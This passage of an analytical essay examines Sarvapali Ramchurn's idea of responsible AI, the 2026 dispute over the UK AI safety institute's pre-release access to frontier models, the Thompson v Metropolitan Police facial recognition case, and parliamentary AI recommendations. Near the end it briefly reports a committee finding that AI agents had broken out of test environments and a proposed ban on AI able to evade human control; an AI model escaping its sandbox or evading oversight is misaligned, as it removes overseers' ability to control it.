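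The study measured opinions immediately after a conversation that participants had agreed to have, so it shows a capacity to persuade but does not show that anyone was harmed. The institute's staff did this work more than a year after its change of name, which counts against critics who thought that a frontier institute would ignore effects on society. Defenders of the division of labour still have to say who should act on the result, because the institute is not a regulator.

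### The dispute over access in 2026

The institute's work on these questions depends on companies letting it see their models. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 that the agreement on testing was not law and that, in theory, the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". By 2024, MPs were worried by reports that the institute had failed to get access to some models before their release.

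In September 2026 the arrangement nearly broke down. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that the institute would reportedly not get to test new models from either company, the second such case in a month for Anthropic. The White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

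Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat in Cabinet, announced on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access after all, and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. He was "very confident" about testing the latest models. He was more careful when asked whether the deal would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

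Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in November, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, that the institute still cannot compel a company to share anything. They judged it highly effective so far, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but thought it should now prove its worth beyond its relationships with the frontier companies. A day later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. A new law might help less than expected because, as the committee acknowledged, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. The committee's list also includes inadequate liability and redress, which Ramchurn complained about in 2024.

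Ramchurn played a small part in the dispute. He contributed to a post about the assessment of frontier AI, *Anthropic's AISI refusal heralds the end of the road for mutual collaboration*, which Responsible AI UK published on 11 September, two days after the first reports about Anthropic. If the title was a forecast, the October announcement counts against it, although Narayan's caution suggests that the forecast may only have been early.

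Ramchurn probably cares about outside checks on frontier models as well as present harms, since he would have had little reason to lend his name to the post if he thought such testing a distraction. His slides also fit this view, as they mention security and misuse alongside bias and privacy. This leaves open what he fears an unchecked model might do, and whether he would put the institute's access ahead of redress for people whom AI has already harmed.

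## What responsible AI asks for and why it draws on many disciplines

Ramchurn calls what he wants from AI "responsible AI". In the University of Southampton's June 2023 announcement, he listed requirements that work as a definition, though he did not offer them as one: technical safety, accountability, and an understanding of how AI affects its users, their rights and society. Engineers can check technical safety on the machine itself. Accountability depends on the people who run the machine, because somebody has to be able to explain a decision and correct it. When nobody has to, there is an accountability gap. The effects on users and society are harder to check because they depend on where people use the system and on whom.

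### Safety, security and misuse

In his slides of April 2024, Ramchurn distinguished between safety, security and misuse, which people often confuse. A system is safe if it "functions as intended with regards to ethics, policy, legal and technical aspects". It is secure if it withstands malicious interference. Even a safe and secure system can be misused if someone puts it to a bad purpose. For example, a police camera that looks for wanted people has a safety failure if it picks out the wrong man, and a security failure if a hacker adds a face to the list. If an officer uses it to follow a former partner, that is misuse, even though the camera is working correctly.

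This idea of safety is broad, and the words "as intended" are a weak point. An employer who wants software to identify union organisers may get a system that works exactly as intended. The mention of ethics and law presumably rules this out, but someone must then decide what ethics and law require, and engineers have no special authority to do that.

Kiden, Yazdanpanah and six colleagues, including Ramchurn, warned Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in *RAi UK Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (2025) that governments and businesses could put rights at risk by misusing "perfectly safe AI tools", at times inadvertently.

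### From testing algorithms to examining systems

Ramchurn calls for a systems-based approach in his slides. An assessor using this approach would consider an algorithm's test results and also ask who chose the settings, who sees the output, what they do with it, and what happens to someone who objects.

The case for many disciplines follows from this, although Ramchurn has stated only parts of it. He said in 2023 that his programme would bring together experts from diverse disciplines and cultures, and his slides call for the wider kind of assessment. The steps connecting these points are a reconstruction. A model can pass its tests and still do harm because of how people use it, as the example of a council looking for benefit fraud showed. Finding such a fault requires knowing how police officers or benefits staff behave and what the law lets them do. Repairing it may mean changing a training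 course or a statute rather than the code. Computer scientists have no particular training in any of this. Ramchurn made a similar point to the technologists in his audience about the problems he had listed: "It doesn't mean we can or should fix all these issues ourselves."

The argument shows that computer science is not enough, but which other disciplines a problem needs can only be settled case by case. RAi UK's core team had about 20 researchers, in fields ranging from deep learning to social psychology and the arts, and some of them will have had little to add on any one system.

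### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition is a useful case because the software is now fairly accurate and people still object to it. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, sets up cameras in public places. Software turns each passing face into numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, officers receive an alert, compare the two pictures and decide what to do. Otherwise, the system deletes the data at once.

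On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the system flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer community worker who was not on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson went to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. Holgate and Farbey (2026), the judges in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, recorded a good deal of evidence about how the system works.

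The software's error rates look good. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested it for the police at a threshold of 0.6. It wrongly matched about one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000. A police witness told the court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and nobody disputed this. Police figures for its use on the street show one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and 10 September 2024. The police raised the threshold to 0.64 that July and recorded 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025.

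Laboratory tests cannot settle where the threshold should be, though. A higher one means that officers bother fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones. The figures also look different for the people the system flags. In the first of those periods, 2.1% of alerts were false, or about one in 48.

The choice of watchlist also affects the number of false matches. In the laboratory test, a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many. The lists that the police used between September 2024 and May 2025 averaged 15,537 people, longer than either list in the test. When the police decide whom to look for, they therefore also affect how many strangers they stop. Under the current policy, they may list suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing people. If they have specific intelligence about a location, they may also list victims of serious crime. Deciding whether victims belong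 on a watchlist takes more than technical expertise.

In Thompson's case the software worked roughly as designed. The man on the watchlist was his brother, who looks like him. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breaching bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned Thompson anyway. He confirmed his identity with a passport photograph on his phone. A better algorithm might have told the brothers apart, but the officers could also have acted on their doubts, and an accuracy test does not measure whether officers do so.

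Under a policy the police adopted in September 2024, an alert alone should not be enough to arrest, search or detain anyone. The police still generally expect officers to approach the person. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement. The warning was about automated decisions in general, but it also applies to an officer who has doubts and carries on.

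Police use of AI must also be lawful. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found fault with South Wales Police's rules for the same technology because they did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could be placed, a problem that more accurate software would not have fixed. Thompson and Carlo argued that London's new policy also left too much to individual officers, and so breached the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly.

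The court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the policy sets clear limits on why, where and against whom the police may use the cameras, and that senior officers must authorise and oversee each deployment. They stressed that they were not judging the merits of facial recognition. The claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate or that the police had breached their duty to consider equality. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) writes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

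One of them is where the police put the cameras. Thompson fears that they often choose areas with larger Black communities. If he is right, Black Londoners will face more false alerts even if the software is equally accurate on every face. Another is how much of London the policy covers. Martin Utley, a mathematician who works mainly on health services, estimated for the claimants that the police could use the cameras in 85% of their district, and later revised this to 62%. The police's analysts arrived at 7.6%, after leaving out private buildings, rivers and other places where the police could not put a camera. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports because they did not help with the legal question. But someone deciding whether Londoners should accept the cameras would want to know which estimate was more accurate.

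So the ruling shows that the policy is clear enough to count as law, not that the system is responsible in Ramchurn's sense.

Thompson did get some redress. He withdrew the first version of his claim, which concerned the policy in force when officers stopped him, and the police agreed to pay him a settlement. But he had lawyers, and Carlo had witnessed the stop. Most people would find it much harder to get redress.

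The police are meanwhile expanding the system. In a six-month trial in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, went to prison for two years, and an account of the system's effects on society has to include that too. The police planned to bring the cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Big Brother Watch wanted them to wait for legislation from Parliament, which was still pending in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout* (2026).

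### Auditing with the people affected

RAi UK has funded research on problems of this kind. In his slides, Ramchurn lists a project on AI accountability in policing and security (AIPAS), led by Babak Akhgar. He also calls more generally for auditing regimes so that decision-makers understand a system's limits.

The programme's main work on auditing is PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), one of its large Keystone Projects, led by the University of Glasgow. Its researchers are developing methods and software tools (the "workbenches") to help people without technical training, including users, regulators and people affected by AI decisions, take part in auditing AI systems. An ordinary audit starts from measures that specialists have chosen. Someone who had been through a stop like Thompson's might instead start with how long officers may hold a person they no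 longer suspect. The method should be judged by whether lay auditors find harms that specialists miss, which has to be tested. Someone with power over the system still has to fix any problems an audit finds.

### Advice to the United Nations and Parliament

Ramchurn co-signed two sets of policy recommendations that cover much of the same ground.

In their 2024 response to the United Nations, Kiden and colleagues drew on 13 survey replies and an online discussion with 20 people. They wanted governments to add legally binding rules to voluntary guidance and to rely less on companies regulating themselves. They also wanted countries to regulate AI wherever people use it, even if the company behind it is registered elsewhere. They thought developers should be responsible for their designs, and users for their choices unless they have no real choice, as with facial recognition in public spaces.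 They asked for guidance to help police staff who buy AI systems, and cited a House of Lords committee that recommended a compulsory register of the algorithms police use.

Their main example of weak accountability was the Post Office scandal, in which more than 900 people who ran local post offices were wrongly convicted because of faulty accounting software called Horizon. Horizon was not AI, but the example still suits their argument because the worst of the harm came from an organisation that trusted its computer over its own people. The response had 25 contributors and is, unsurprisingly, inconsistent in places. It calls for binding rules in one passage but describes new legislation as reinventing the wheel in another.

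The 2025 evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights is more specific, and opens with the government's plan to use facial analysis to estimate the age of asylum seekers who say they are children. Banks and shops already use similar technology. But Ramchurn and the other authors cite research that found trauma can make children age faster, so a system that works on a bank's customers might mistake a traumatised child for an adult. The studies they cite are about the body and brain, so researchers would still have to test whether the effect shows in faces. Still, it is a good example of how a child psychologist might notice a fault that an engineer could easily miss.

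The authors also set out how responsibility for harm might work. If a system injures someone just after a nationwide software update, the developer may seem responsible, but one user's settings may have caused the failure. They therefore wanted rules for working out who caused what, both to explain past failures and to prevent future ones. They also complained that the government's plan for AI gave people no way to appeal against AI-driven decisions.

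The evidence and the committee's report of September 2026 compare as follows:

| Issue | The 2025 evidence | The committee's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Developers, owners or users, depending on who caused the harm | Everyone in the supply chain, according to their role and the risk |
| Type of rules | Separate rules for each sector, stricter where failure is dangerous | One AI Bill, with heavier duties for riskier systems |
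| Oversight | An external advisory or oversight body | A single statutory regulator that can impose sanctions |
| Before release | Discussion of regulation from the design stage | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| Very powerful AI | No proposal | A ban if it risks widespread and very serious harm |

The committee agrees with the evidence that responsibility should cover the whole life of a system and that people need a way to challenge decisions. This agreement does not show that the evidence changed the committee's mind, since it was one of many submissions.

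The eight authors thought insurance or compensation might be enough for minor harms in less critical areas, but that healthcare and aviation needed stricter duties. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought relying on sector-specific law was part of the problem, because it leaves gaps between sectors. The two ideas can be combined, since a single regulator could write different codes for hospitals and airlines. But the committee has the stronger argument about gaps, because someone harmed by an AI system may not know which regulator to go to. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators in Britain have some responsibility for AI.

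The committee also went further on catastrophic risk than anything Ramchurn is known to have signed. It had heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the dangers of superintelligence. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee recommended a ban on developing or providing AI so powerful that it risks very serious harm, including systems with "the capacity to evade effective human control". A concern for rights need not draw attention away from catastrophic risk, since this human rights committee started from present harms and proposed a stricter rule for frontier AI than the Bletchley summit did.

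### Doubts about the idea

Responsible AI covers many problems, but the material contains a rough way to rank them, by how bad a failure would be. Ramchurn's slides include the question of what principles suit contexts with "high consequences of failure", and the 2025 evidence treats healthcare more strictly than less critical areas. This ranking is the best reply to a sceptic who says that responsible AI covers too much to be useful. The concerns in the slides run from privacy to sustainability, and the programme's public meetings ranged from manufacturing to defence, so a list of them alone would be little help to a minister with a limited budget. Ramchurn has not made this reply himself; it is pieced together from his slides and a joint paper. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to put present harms first, because ranking by the size of the possible harm puts catastrophic risk near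 the top unless it is very improbable, and the definition of responsible AI does not specify how improbable it is.

A more specific worry is that rules for each sector can miss some dangers. A general model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not belong to healthcare or finance, so a regulator that looks only at how hospitals and banks use it may never see the danger. Such a regulator also misses models that a company uses only internally, which can cause harm before there is a product for any sector to regulate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on this internal use among the gaps in British AI safety, and reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments.

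One possible reply is that responsible AI never depended on sector rules alone. In their evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Ramchurn and his seven co-authors wanted liability to start with the earliest design work, and a systems-based assessment could treat a laboratory, its staff and its servers as the system. This reply is again a reconstruction, and it is only partly convincing. Liability mostly applies after the damage is done, and they did not propose any power to inspect a model or stop its release. To meet the objection, they would need something like the prior approval that the committee went on to recommend.

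People whose salaries come from a programme on responsible AI have an interest in finding that the world needs more of it. Kiden and colleagues suggested that academics can offer views free of financial ties to big technology companies, but academics without those ties can still have other interests. Ramchurn's slides invite outside partners to invest in the programme, with benefits that include early drafts of white papers and a speaking slot. The 2025 evidence recommends research tools for tracing responsibility and cites its authors' own work on them, including a paper that Ramchurn co-wrote. Citing one's own work is normal in academic writing, but a reader should notice it here.

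Ramchurn is not known to have answered this criticism. His best defence is that readers can check the main claim without trusting anyone the programme pays. The facts of Thompson's stop come from a court where the police had every chance to dispute them, and they show that he got into trouble because of what people did with an alert. The recommendation for more research deserves more scepticism than the one for better redress, because researchers gain directly from research funding and very little from redress.
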